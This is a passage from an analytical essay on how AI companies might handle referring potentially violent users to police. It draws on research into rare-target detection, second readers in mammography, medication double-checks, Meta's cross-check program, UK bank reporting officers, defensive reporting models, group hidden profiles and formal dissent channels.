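Haste is only part of the explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people remain about as good at telling them from other things but demand more evidence before they say yes. The shift was large, about 1.8 standard deviations, although small studies tended to report bigger effects, which suggests that some weak results went unpublished. For a review team, this is like raising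 the threshold for escalation without deciding to. In the earlier example with bell curves, raising the threshold from a score of 2 to 3 cut the number of real threats caught from 5 to 1.6.

Feedback makes the shift larger, because someone who learns after every answer whether she was right is repeatedly told that nothing was there. According to Caruso and colleagues, the effect can reverse when people sort items into categories without feedback, so that they start to count milder examples as real ones become rarer. Deciding whether a message is a threat is at least partly a sorting task, and reviewers seldom learn what a user went on to do, so rarity alone might make them too suspicious. But managers who reject nearly every escalation give reviewers much the same feedback as the volunteers got.

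Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a large American hospital's normal workload, where about one case in 100 then showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

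The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment and that no patient depended on it. But they would probably try harder in the clinic, so the rarity of cancer there is the more plausible explanation. If two radiologists each missed 30 percent of cancers and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 91 percent, about as many as one radiologist who expects cancer in every other case.

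Larger studies of real screening have looked at tiredness rather than rarity. In the English CO-OPS trial, some second readers went through each batch of mammograms in the opposite order from the first reader, so that the two would not both be tired when they reached the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reported that this made no difference to how many cancers they found. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to follow readers through long sessions. By the 200th woman after a break, readers recalled 3.2 percent of women, down from 4.7 percent, but found cancers at about the same rate.

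Cancer was equally rare at the beginning and end of a session, so these results neither confirm nor refute the low-prevalence effect. They show that experts can become more reluctant to raise an alarm without missing noticeably more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that mammogram readers in England recall so many women that those they stop recalling as a session goes on have only minimal signs of cancer. A team that already refers only the clearest cases has no such margin, so any further reluctance will cause it to miss real threats.

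Companies could counter the effect by planting fake threats in the queue. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes experiments that did this in a simulated screening task. Volunteers found more of the real targets, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled, and they were no better at telling targets from non-targets. Planted cases are useful for measuring what reviewers miss, but as a remedy they work like a lower threshold for escalation, which a company can set without deceiving anyone.

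### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right patient, drug and dose for herself and then compares her answers with the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse tells her the answer ("ten milligrams, agreed?") and she confirms it.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Only three of the studies were good quality. One of those found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no difference, and the third measured only how often nurses carried out the check. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarizes a review of double-checking and notes that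 most studies comparing it with single-checking did not establish whether the checks were independent.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave more than 5,000 doses. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses carried out an independent check for 36 of these, or 1 percent, and a primed check for more than 90 percent. Doses that got the required check were about as likely to involve an error as those with an incomplete check or none.

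The study therefore shows that primed checks achieve little, but it included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work. When the rules let nurses choose, they asked a colleague to check about a quarter of the doses, and errors were less common in those doses. Nurses may pay more attention to checks they choose to do, or the nurses who ask for checks may be more careful anyway.

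Other evidence is mixed. A retrospective audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found that errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked. But *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, found that participants typically completed only one of the seven steps of a double-check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double-Checking* lists the usual obstacles, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and the feeling that the check isn't necessary.

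Review teams have most of these problems too. When a reviewer asks a colleague, "This is just a screenplay, right?", the question primes the colleague to agree, but the record will show that two people examined the case. The company's software can prevent this better than a hospital ward can, by sending the conversation to someone who doesn't know a colleague has already read it and keeping the case open until both have entered a verdict. A manager can then check how often the two disagree. If they almost never do, both may be very accurate, or the second reviewer may not be reading the conversations.

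### Meta's cross-check program

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used second review mainly to avoid removing posts by mistake. Its cross-check program kept lists of users, including politicians, celebrities and business partners. When the first assessment found that a listed user's post broke the rules, Meta left the post up until more reviewers had looked at it. For most other users, Meta removed such posts at once.

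Meta had a reason for caution. It told the Oversight Board, an independent body it set up to review its content decisions, that it took about 100 million enforcement actions a day. Even if 99 percent were correct, it would make a million mistakes a day, and wrongly removing a president's post would make the news.

But cross-check delayed correct removals as well as wrongful ones. In a December 2022 policy advisory opinion, the Board reported that decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, so harmful posts stayed up during the period when they got most of their views. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that after a famous footballer posted intimate pictures of a woman in 2019, moderators could not remove them for more than a day, and tens of millions of people saw them.

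The Board thought that the program served Meta's business interests more than its stated commitment to human rights. It also found no sign that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, which is surprising for a program meant to improve accuracy. Meta presumably heard from celebrities whose posts it wrongly removed, and much less from people harmed by posts it left up.

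Cross-check is a both-must-agree rule in which several people must approve an action but nobody has to approve inaction. The company does nothing while a case waits in the queue. The Board recommended removing or hiding the most severe posts during the review. An AI company can't take back a call to the police, but it could pause a user's account and move the case to the front of the specialists' queue while reviewers settle a disagreement.

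In March 2023, Meta accepted most of the Board's 32 recommendations in full or in part. It has since extended the both-must-agree approach to more ordinary users. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that more removals would require several reviewers to agree, and that AI models would give a second opinion on some posts before the company acted. Meta said its automated systems would keep looking for the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation.

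This may well be right for ordinary arguments about politics, because a wrongful removal is about as bad as a rude post that stays up. The two errors are not equally bad when the case is a possible shooting. A trust and safety department that handles both kinds of case could easily extend its habit of double-checking every action to referrals, which would lose half of the real threats in the example.

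### Giving dismissed cases a second reader

To find missed threats, a second reviewer has to read cases that the first one dismissed. She should read them before learning the first reviewer's verdict, and she should be able to escalate a case without that reviewer's consent. The evidence is strongest for letting her escalate alone, since the Norwegian program would have missed nearly a quarter of the cancers it detected if both readers had needed to agree. The evidence for hiding the verdict is weaker. Hiding it made no measurable difference to missed cancers in England, but the medication studies give another reason to require it.

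A company can have the second reviewer read only some of the 9,793 dismissals. Suppose its software picks the 10 percent that look most worrying, and these 979 cases include two of the three threats that the first reviewer missed. If the second reviewer catches 70 percent of the threats she sees, she finds 1.4 more on average. The harmless users in this group look more alarming than most, so she might wrongly escalate 5 percent of them instead of 2 percent. That makes about 49 needless escalations, or 35 per extra threat found, compared with 93 per extra threat when she reads every dismissal.

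A good place to start second reviews would be the accounts that the company has banned for violence but not referred. There are fewer of them, and someone has already judged that the user did something serious. The second reviewer should preferably have a different background from the first, such as psychology or police work, because a colleague with the same training is likely to make the same mistakes.

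Second review of this kind would have made little difference to the Tumbler Ridge account, which had already reached senior managers. A rule that lets either reviewer escalate a case only gets it to the next person, a specialist who may still need approval from a manager and then a lawyer.

The two reviewers should also not have to settle their disagreement before the case is escalated. Discussing it may help, since one may know something the other missed. But if the second reviewer has to persuade the first before she can escalate, the team is again requiring both to agree, whatever its written policy says.

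## Named reporting officers in banks

A second reader can keep a case from being dropped, but somebody still has to decide whether to report it outside the company. In British banks, a named person called the nominated officer makes that decision and can go to prison for failing to report. Like AI companies, banks search private records for a few serious cases and pass them to the authorities. But banks file far more reports, and their main problem is that many of them are of little use.

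### From alert to report

Suppose a café that usually takes £3,000 a week receives £40,000 in two days from a dozen strangers, and the owner asks the bank to send it all abroad. The bank's software raises an alert, and an analyst looks at the account's history. If she suspects money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime), she passes the alert to the nominated officer. Otherwise, she closes it. The officer makes his own assessment and, if he also suspects laundering, sends a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency (NCA).

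If the payment hasn't gone out yet, the bank can ask the NCA for consent to make it. The bank then holds the money for up to seven working days and may go ahead if it hears nothing by then. If the NCA refuses, the hold lasts another 31 days, and a court can extend it by up to 186 more. Staff commit an offense if they tip off the customer in a way that could harm an investigation.

### The officer's personal liability

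Staff have a legal duty to report a suspicion either to the nominated officer or directly to the NCA. Once an analyst has told the officer, responsibility passes to the officer. Under section 331 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, an officer who knows or suspects that somebody is laundering money commits a crime by not reporting it "as soon as is practicable". The same applies to an officer who suspected nothing but had reasonable grounds to. The maximum sentence is five years, according to the Gambling Commission, which regulates casinos under the same law.

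The threshold for suspicion is very low. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, explains in *Anti-money laundering* (2019) that the courts take suspicion to mean thinking there is "a possibility, which is more than fanciful", but a vague feeling of unease is not enough.

The officer has a defense if he had a reasonable excuse for not reporting, and a court must consider whether he followed approved guidance. If someone does report, the Act also protects them from claims that they broke a customer's confidence. A lawyers' association told the Law Commission that the courts will side with a bank whose suspicion was genuine, even if it lacked reasonable grounds.

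This arrangement addresses two of the problems in the Tumbler Ridge case. Everyone knows who decides, and the officer can't safely let a manager or lawyer talk him out of a report, because he would be the one on trial. An analyst who distrusts him can report directly to the NCA. At OpenAI, by the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, the investigators could only recommend a referral, and the company has never said who refused it.

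### Reports made out of fear

The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS’ decision to update its guidance mean an increase in prosecutions* (2021) notes that prosecutors had seldom charged anyone with failing to report, but had just decided that they could do so even without enough evidence that any laundering took place.

The threat of prosecution still seems to make officers report. Nominated officers and other reporters told the Law Commission that fear of personal criminal liability often overrode their rational judgment. The Commission's researchers read 563 requests for consent, about a week's worth. On the information given, roughly 15 percent did not meet the low standard of suspicion, and only about half contained reasonable grounds for it. In a sample of 100 ordinary reports, 13 did not meet the standard and 32 contained reasonable grounds.

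One bank delayed a payment of under £100 to an ordinary shop in Amsterdam because the customer might have been buying lawful items that a drug user could use. At another bank, one investigator reviewed and closed an automated alert, but a second investigator reported the customer without adding any reason for suspicion. Either investigator could escalate the case, and they could be punished only for failing to report.

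Needless reports also hurt customers. A barrister who owned a small business found his accounts frozen at Christmas, leaving him with £20 in cash. His bank couldn't tell him why, and he had to get an urgent injunction to access his money.

The Law Commission identified personal liability as only one of four causes of defensive reporting, along with the low threshold, confusion about the rules and confusion about what suspicion means. The United States provides a rough check on how much personal liability matters, because the duty to report there falls mainly on the bank rather than on one employee. American institutions file about 14 suspicious activity reports a year per 1,000 inhabitants, and British ones about 13. The two countries define and count reports differently, so the similarity is partly luck. Still, American banks also report defensively, which suggests that the one-sided penalty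 matters more than whether it falls on a person or a company.

### The Senior Managers Regime

Since 2016, British regulators have extended named accountability to the people who run banks. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities, and the head of money laundering reporting is one of the listed roles. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine the manager in charge of that area, but they have to show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach, even if it was serious.

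The official evaluations are favorable, but they are weak evidence because neither isolated the regime's effect on misconduct. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the largest banks, reported in 2020 that about 95 percent of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behavior, though firms have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor this. The Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, found in 2019 that senior managers took their responsibilities seriously, but that many firms could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their business.

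Regulators have fined very few people under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. This precedent is useful to anyone who relies on an anonymous reporting line, because a promise not to trace complaints is more credible if regulators fine a boss who breaks it.

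The regime has at least made it easy to see who was responsible for what. If OpenAI had kept such a statement of responsibilities, the families suing over Tumbler Ridge might now be arguing about whether a particular executive acted reasonably rather than who made the decision.

### How many reports anyone uses

The NCA received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), a newsletter for insolvency practitioners. Banks and building societies filed most of them. The total was 463,938 seven years earlier. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports that it peaked at about 901,000 in 2021–22.

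American financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the agency that collects them. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, which the law requires whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing.

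Nobody publishes the share of suspicious activity reports that leads to anything. In 2018 an international evaluation found that British reports contributed to around 7,900 investigations a year, or about 17 investigations for every 1,000 reports. Several reports can contribute to one investigation, so the share of reports that proved useful may be higher than 1.7%.

In the United States, FinCEN lists how many of the year's reports named people in five FBI investigative programs. The total is about 20,100, or fewer than one report in 200. Other agencies also use the reports, and a report can become relevant years after a bank files it.

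The figures look much better from the investigators' side. Criminal investigators at the American tax agency, the IRS (2026), found bank filings on the main subject in almost 89 percent of their cases, and 11.7 percent of their investigations began with one. British officials credit the reports with 36 percent (£230.4m) of the value of the assets that authorities kept from criminals in the financial year ending in 2023 (UK government, *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report*; AMLP Forum, *UK’s Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report shows SARs contributed £230.4m*).

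Both sets of figures can be true. An investigator who already has a suspect can search the database for his name, and the millions of other reports don't get in her way. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches in the year. But a warning that someone may shoot his former girlfriend on Saturday is useless in an archive, because a person has to read it and act on it before then. If a police department received violence reports with the same proportion of useful to useless as the bank reports, it would probably miss the ones that mattered. An archive of such reports would also consist largely of harmless people's private conversations.

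### Takáts's model of crying wolf

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts explained how banks could report so much that the authorities learn nothing from the reports. Takáts modeled a bank that can spend money on checking a payment. The check gives a warning sign that is informative but sometimes wrong. The bank then decides whether to report, and the government decides how hard to investigate. The government fines the bank if it catches laundering that the bank did not report, but never fines it for reporting an innocent customer.

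The report itself is crude. The government learns that the bank reported the payment, but not how worried the bank was.

In an invented example, a bank handles 10,000 payments, of which 100 are laundering. Its check is right 90 percent of the time, so it flags 90 of the laundering payments and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. One in 12 flagged payments is laundering, compared with one in 892 unflagged ones.

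Suppose a report costs the bank $50 in staff time and the government catches 5 percent of unreported laundering. A payment that looks clean has a one in 892 chance of being laundering, so if the bank doesn't report it, the chance of a fine is 5 percent of that, or about one in 17,800. Not reporting is therefore cheaper on average if the fine is below about $892,000. Above that, reporting is cheaper, even though the bank thinks the customer is almost certainly honest.

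In general, if *b* is the chance that a clean-looking payment is laundering, *I* the chance that the government catches it, F the fine and *c* the cost of a report, the bank reports everything when:

*b* × *I* × F > *c*

Fines can also be too low. If checking a payment costs $10, the bank won't check any unless the fine is above about $34,000.

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports per 10,000 payments | Laundering among reported payments |
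|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $34,000 | Checks nothing | 0 | – |
| About $34,000 to $892,000 | Reports payments with a warning | 1,080 | 1 in 12 |
| Above about $892,000 | Reports everything | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

If the police have time to investigate 100 reports, they find about eight launderers when the fine is in the middle range and one when it is too high, the same as if they picked 100 payments at random. When the fine is too high, the bank has paid for every check and knows which customers look suspicious, but the police can't tell which ones from its reports.

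The model implies that a government that becomes more worried about a crime should lower the fine for failing to report it, because the government will also investigate harder, which already makes a missed report riskier for the bank. In the example, if the chance of catching unreported laundering doubles to 10 percent, the highest safe fine falls by half, to about $446,000. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States increased both its investigations and its fines.

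Takáts proposes lower fines, a period of immunity for banks with a good reporting record, and a fee for each report. The fee makes false alarms cost the bank money. If the fee raised the cost of a report from $50 to $500, the fine could rise to about $8.9 million before the bank started to report everyone.

### Whether banks really cry wolf

American data from the time fit the model. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Fines rose too, but prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that institutions seemed to think they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, regardless of what they suspected.

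Prosecutions are a poor measure of whether the reports were informative, though. Federal agents had other priorities after September 2001, a report can help convict somebody of fraud or drug dealing without producing a laundering case, and nobody knows how much laundering there was.

Better evidence points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections, using other banks to account for general trends. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Italian banks were apparently in the middle row of the table, where more pressure still produces useful information.

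The British sample doesn't fit the extreme version of the model either, since about 85 percent of the requests for consent met the standard. Crying wolf is best seen as a risk that grows with the penalty, and penalties have grown. FinCEN's fines for neglecting these reports came to $35 million in 2004. In fiscal year 2025, it imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties on three businesses, including TD Bank.

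An AI company could also avoid the problem of crude reports by sending the police the user's messages, the chatbot's replies and an estimate of how likely the user is to act. If it reported 300 people and ranked them honestly, officers could start with those most likely to act. But a company that fears lawsuits over missed cases has a reason to describe every user as alarming.

### Wider reporting laws in child protection

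American child protection laws follow the same pattern. A teacher or doctor who fails to report suspected abuse can be prosecuted, while one who reports in good faith is immune from liability even if the suspicion proves wrong.

Pennsylvania expanded its child abuse reporting law after the case of Jerry Sandusky, a Penn State University football coach who abused boys for years. In 2001 an assistant saw him with a boy in the showers and told the head coach, who told his superiors, but nobody called the police. State law at the time let employees of schools and other institutions meet their duty to report by telling the person in charge. From the end of 2014, they had to call the state hotline themselves. The state also lengthened the list of people who must report, raised the penalties and broadened its definition of abuse.

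According to the state's annual counts, reports rose from about 29,300 in 2014 to about 40,600 in 2015, and confirmed cases rose from about 3,300 to about 4,200. The state confirmed one report in nine before the change, and about one in 13 of the additional reports. The new law therefore brought in weaker reports, but they still had value, because 900 more confirmed cases is a large number of children. Some of the increase in confirmed cases must come from the broader definition, which let the state confirm cases that would not have counted before.

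Some states go further and require every adult to report. Ho, Gross and Bettencourt compared states with and without such laws in a 2017 study of physical abuse. They did not find that universal duties led to more confirmed cases, and reports were less likely to be confirmed in states that had them. States that adopt these laws may differ in other ways, and an unconfirmed report isn't necessarily false, because investigators often can't establish what happened. But the comparison gives little support to the idea that widening the duty helps identify more abused children.

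Professionals may stay silent even when the law requires them to report. The clinicians in Flaherty's study all had this duty, but they left many likely cases of abuse unreported. A hotline can receive many weak reports while doctors fail to report some of the strong ones.

The Sandusky case also shows a weakness of the nominated officer. If all suspicions go through one person, that person can suppress all of them. Pennsylvania responded by requiring everyone to report directly to the authorities, which avoids that problem but overloads the hotline. In British banks, staff normally tell the officer but can go to the authorities themselves, a compromise that seems better than either.

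### Why illegal images are easier to report than threats

One law already requires AI companies to report child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse, through its CyberTipline. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. It filed these reports at roughly 300 times the rate at which the company later said it referred users to the police over violence.

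The difference is mostly reasonable. Possessing such an image is itself a crime, so the report contains evidence of something that has already happened. A report about violence usually contains a prediction, and the messages may be legal. Software that matches images to a list of known ones gives the same answer every time, whereas two careful people can disagree about whether a message is a plan or a screenplay. The police can also check an image by looking at it, but they have to investigate the person to check a prediction.

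The base rates differ too. Suppose 95 of every 100 matched images are illegal. A company that reports all 100 wrongly accuses five people. If it reported all 10,000 accounts flagged for violence in the earlier example, it would accuse 9,990 harmless people to reach ten dangerous ones. The same one-sided law could do far more harm with conversations than it does with images, so there is reason to be careful about the reporting duties that governments have proposed for AI companies.

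Even images are sometimes hard to judge. In 2022 *The New York Times* described a father who had photographed his son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, Google reported him, and the police investigated and cleared him. The picture was new, so it could not be matched to a list of known images, and somebody had to judge what it meant.

The volume of reports is also a burden. The CyberTipline received about 36 million in 2023. Stanford researchers interviewed police officers and others for a 2024 report and found that officers struggled to decide which reports to investigate first, partly because many companies left out useful details. Two reports could look alike even though only one led to a man who was abusing a child. Police who struggle to rank reports about illegal images would find it much harder to rank reports about angry conversations.

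### Answering for reasoning or for results

Research on accountability helps explain why naming a reporting officer can produce either careful judgment or defensive paperwork. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that telling people they will have to justify themselves often does not improve their judgment. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who have already decided look for ways to defend the decision.

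People think harder and more self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. They should expect the audience to be well informed, to care about accuracy and to have a legitimate reason for asking. The audience should also be interested in how they reached the decision rather than only in how it turned out.

In a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw, students who had backed a product that then did badly had to decide whether to put more money into it. They were less inclined to do so if they expected to be judged on how they made the decision than if they expected to be judged on the results. A reviewer who dismissed concerns about a user in March and sees him again in May is in a similar position, since escalating now means admitting that she may have been wrong.

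A later study complicates this. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand volunteers in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Volunteers held accountable for their accuracy forecast better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but the reasoning group was better at sharing what it knew.

The two findings are compatible if outcomes can be informative. A forecaster learns the answer to each question within months, and the scoring penalizes her both for saying 90 percent when the event doesn't happen and for saying 10 percent when it does. A reviewer almost never learns what a user went on to do. If the company judges her by outcomes, in practice it will judge her by a single death or a single angry customer, and both depend heavily on luck. So companies should mostly judge reviewers on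 their reasoning, and also use outcomes where they have them, for example on test cases with a known answer.

The nominated officer's position is poor by Lerner and Tetlock's standards because he knows exactly what his audience wants, since nobody will prosecute him for a needless report. The Senior Managers Regime is closer to what they recommend because a manager has to show that she took reasonable steps. But she can also collect paperwork that makes her steps look reasonable.

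Accountability can also make people too timid to act. In a 1994 experiment, Tetlock and Boettger asked people whether to allow a drug that would save some patients and kill others. Those who had to justify their decisions were more likely to delay or pass the decision to someone else when approval would create victims. A false referral also harms the person reported, who may take legal action.

### Who is named, and for which mistakes

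Naming a person makes it more likely that somebody will act, as it did when researchers named a safety lead for a team of AI agents. But that person will try to avoid whichever mistake she would have to answer for. In a bank that mistake is a missed report, but at an AI company it has usually been a false referral, because missed cases rarely come to light. An AI company that copied the banks' nominated officer role without changing which mistake the officer answers for might get fewer referrals.

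The earlier threshold formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the company considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false referral, which puts the threshold at 1 percent. The officer is blamed for half of her false referrals but only one in 200 of her misses, because the rest stay hidden. For her, a miss is therefore 99 × 0.005 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.99 times as bad as a false referral. This puts her personal threshold at about 50 percent, regardless of the written policy. If the company stopped blaming her for false referrals, her threshold would fall to zero and she would refer everyone.

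To bring her back to 1 percent, the company has to count both kinds of mistake and find them at similar rates, so it has to examine some of the cases she closed as carefully as the ones she referred.

The company also has to decide what she answers for. She can reasonably answer for whether she read the whole conversation, estimated the risk, applied the threshold, decided in time and wrote down why, but not for whether a stranger commits murder. If a user she rated at half a percent risk attacks somebody, her notes may show that she did her job properly, and she needs to know in advance that the company will accept this.

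She must also have the power to decide. British rules require a bank's money laundering reporting officer to have enough authority, independence and information for the job. If an AI company names an investigator but lets a manager or lawyer refuse her referrals, the manager or lawyer is making the decision. Whoever can refuse should have to sign the refusal and give reasons, and the same auditor should check them, so that the investigator isn't blamed for a decision she didn't make.

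## Devil's advocates and formal dissent channels

A named officer may decide a case wrongly while somebody on the team can see why. Organizations have several ways to make use of that person, or to create one if everybody agrees:

- A devil's advocate is a member of the group whom the leader assigns to argue against the preferred decision, whatever she really thinks.
- A second person or team can build the opposite case and present it as a rival plan, which researchers call dialectical inquiry.
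- A protected channel lets an employee who sincerely disagrees file an objection and get an answer, with a promise that nobody will punish her.
- A right to escalate lets her send the case to another decision-maker without her manager's consent.

Nobody will use a dissent channel if all of a company's reviewers think a user is harmless. When managers overrule worried investigators, the company already has real disagreement and doesn't need to assign a devil's advocate.

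### Facts that only one person knows

Suppose four employees meet to discuss a user who has written about attacking his old office. All four have read a summary saying he is a long-standing customer who writes thrillers and has found a new job. One also knows that he asked when the security guards change shifts. Another has seen him compare rifle prices, a third has found an older account of his that the company banned, and the fourth has noticed that his thriller has had no new chapters since March.

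Each of the four members has several reassuring facts and one worrying one, so all four arrive expecting to dismiss the case. Together they have four worrying facts, and if they shared them, they would probably call the police. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because nobody can see the right answer until the members combine what they know.

Stasser and Titus (1985) used hidden profiles in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four university students chose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight attractive traits, and each rival had four. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read about all four of the best candidate's faults but only two of his attractive traits, so a rival looked better. These groups still had every fact between them, and Stasser and Titus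 had warned them that their information might differ.

| What the members read | Members who favored the best candidate before discussion | Members who favored him afterwards | Groups that chose him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Different facts, mostly favoring the same rival | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Different facts, with support split between two rivals | 21% | 17% | 12% |

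When the researchers divided the facts among group members, only 18 percent of groups chose the best candidate, and discussion did not improve his chances. In each of the seven groups that chose him, at least two members already preferred him before the discussion began.

Facts that more members know come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each of four members independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all four know has a 76 percent chance of coming up, compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one knows. Members also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer.

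In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much of the unshared information the group discussed. Whoever runs a case meeting could therefore ask each person what they know that isn't in the summary before anyone gives an opinion.

Reviewers may find this harder than most groups. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (Stasser and Stewart, 1992), students tried to identify the culprit in a murder mystery. They did better when they believed they had enough clues to solve it than when they believed they could only make a judgment. Reviewers know they can't prove what a stranger intends, so they are in the same position as the students who did worse.

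### Groups that start out divided

Stasser and Titus had expected groups whose members preferred different candidates to exchange more information and so find the best candidate more often. They found no evidence of this, but a later study gave the idea more support. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision with four candidates, and controlled which candidates the members preferred before they met.

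When all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, only 7 percent of groups found the right one. When they disagreed but all preferred wrong candidates, 26 percent did. When one of the disagreeing members preferred the right candidate, 62 percent did. It made no difference whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

So a dissenter can help a group even if she is wrong. The divided groups talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for the groups that agreed from the start, and mentioned 71 percent of the available facts, compared with 54 percent. One group that agreed mentioned no facts about the candidates before choosing.

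But nearly three-quarters of the groups whose dissenters were wrong still failed. Disagreement may also help less outside the laboratory, where people have careers and old quarrels to think about. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a meta-analysis of 78 articles about disagreement over company strategy, notes that four decades of research had not produced consistent findings.

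### Arguing a case you don't believe

If real disagreement helps, a company could try to produce it by appointing a devil's advocate. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled the early experiments and, as De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize it, found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, add that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had beaten an "expert" approach, in which the group gets a recommendation without any organized challenge.

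The experiments show that challenging a recommendation is better than leaving it unchallenged, but not that an assigned critic is as useful as a sincere one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also point out that these techniques structure the discussion, which might by itself explain the benefit.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested devil's advocates on the problem that Stasser and Titus identified. Groups with an advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. The researchers warn that the benefit may be smaller when the right answer is harder to uncover.

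Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her account of an experiment in which people heard identical arguments from someone who either believed them or was playing devil's advocate, and then listed their thoughts. Sincere dissent led people to think about both sides. After hearing a devil's advocate, people mostly thought of more reasons for what they already believed.

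In 2001, Nemeth and her colleagues measured how many solutions people produced and how good the solutions were. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose own view was unknown. People who faced the sincere dissenter did better than those who faced any of the devil's advocates. Assigning someone the role seems to weaken her arguments even when everyone knows she believes them.

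Neither experiment shows that sincere dissent leads to more correct decisions about dangerous people. Reviewers have to choose between a few options and aren't rewarded for generating more. Some evidence supports using sincere dissent and a devil's advocate together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups were less inclined to stick with a losing choice if their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

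A manager also has a statistical reason to take assigned dissent less seriously. Suppose 1 percent of the users a team is about to dismiss are dangerous. A sincere reviewer objects to dismissing 60 percent of the dangerous users and 5 percent of the harmless ones. When she objects, the chance that the user is dangerous rises from 1 percent to about 11 percent. A devil's advocate objects every time because that is her job, so her objection alone leaves the chance at 1 percent, although she may mention a fact the manager had missed.

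### The nuclear regulator's dissent program

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has had a formal channel for sincere dissent for decades. Staff who disagree with a draft can use a separate procedure called non-concurrence. Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion. The current directive, NRC (2023), sets out the steps:

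1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement with managers first.
2. If that fails, she files a form that explains her view, what could happen if the agency ignores it and how urgent it is. She can also suggest members for the review panel.
3. A program manager has ten business days to decide whether the case qualifies, and may spend another ten trying to settle it informally.
4. A panel of NRC experts who are independent of the issue reviews the case and writes a report.
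5. A senior official, usually the head of the office or region responsible, makes a decision and explains it to her. The goal is to finish within 135 business days of filing.
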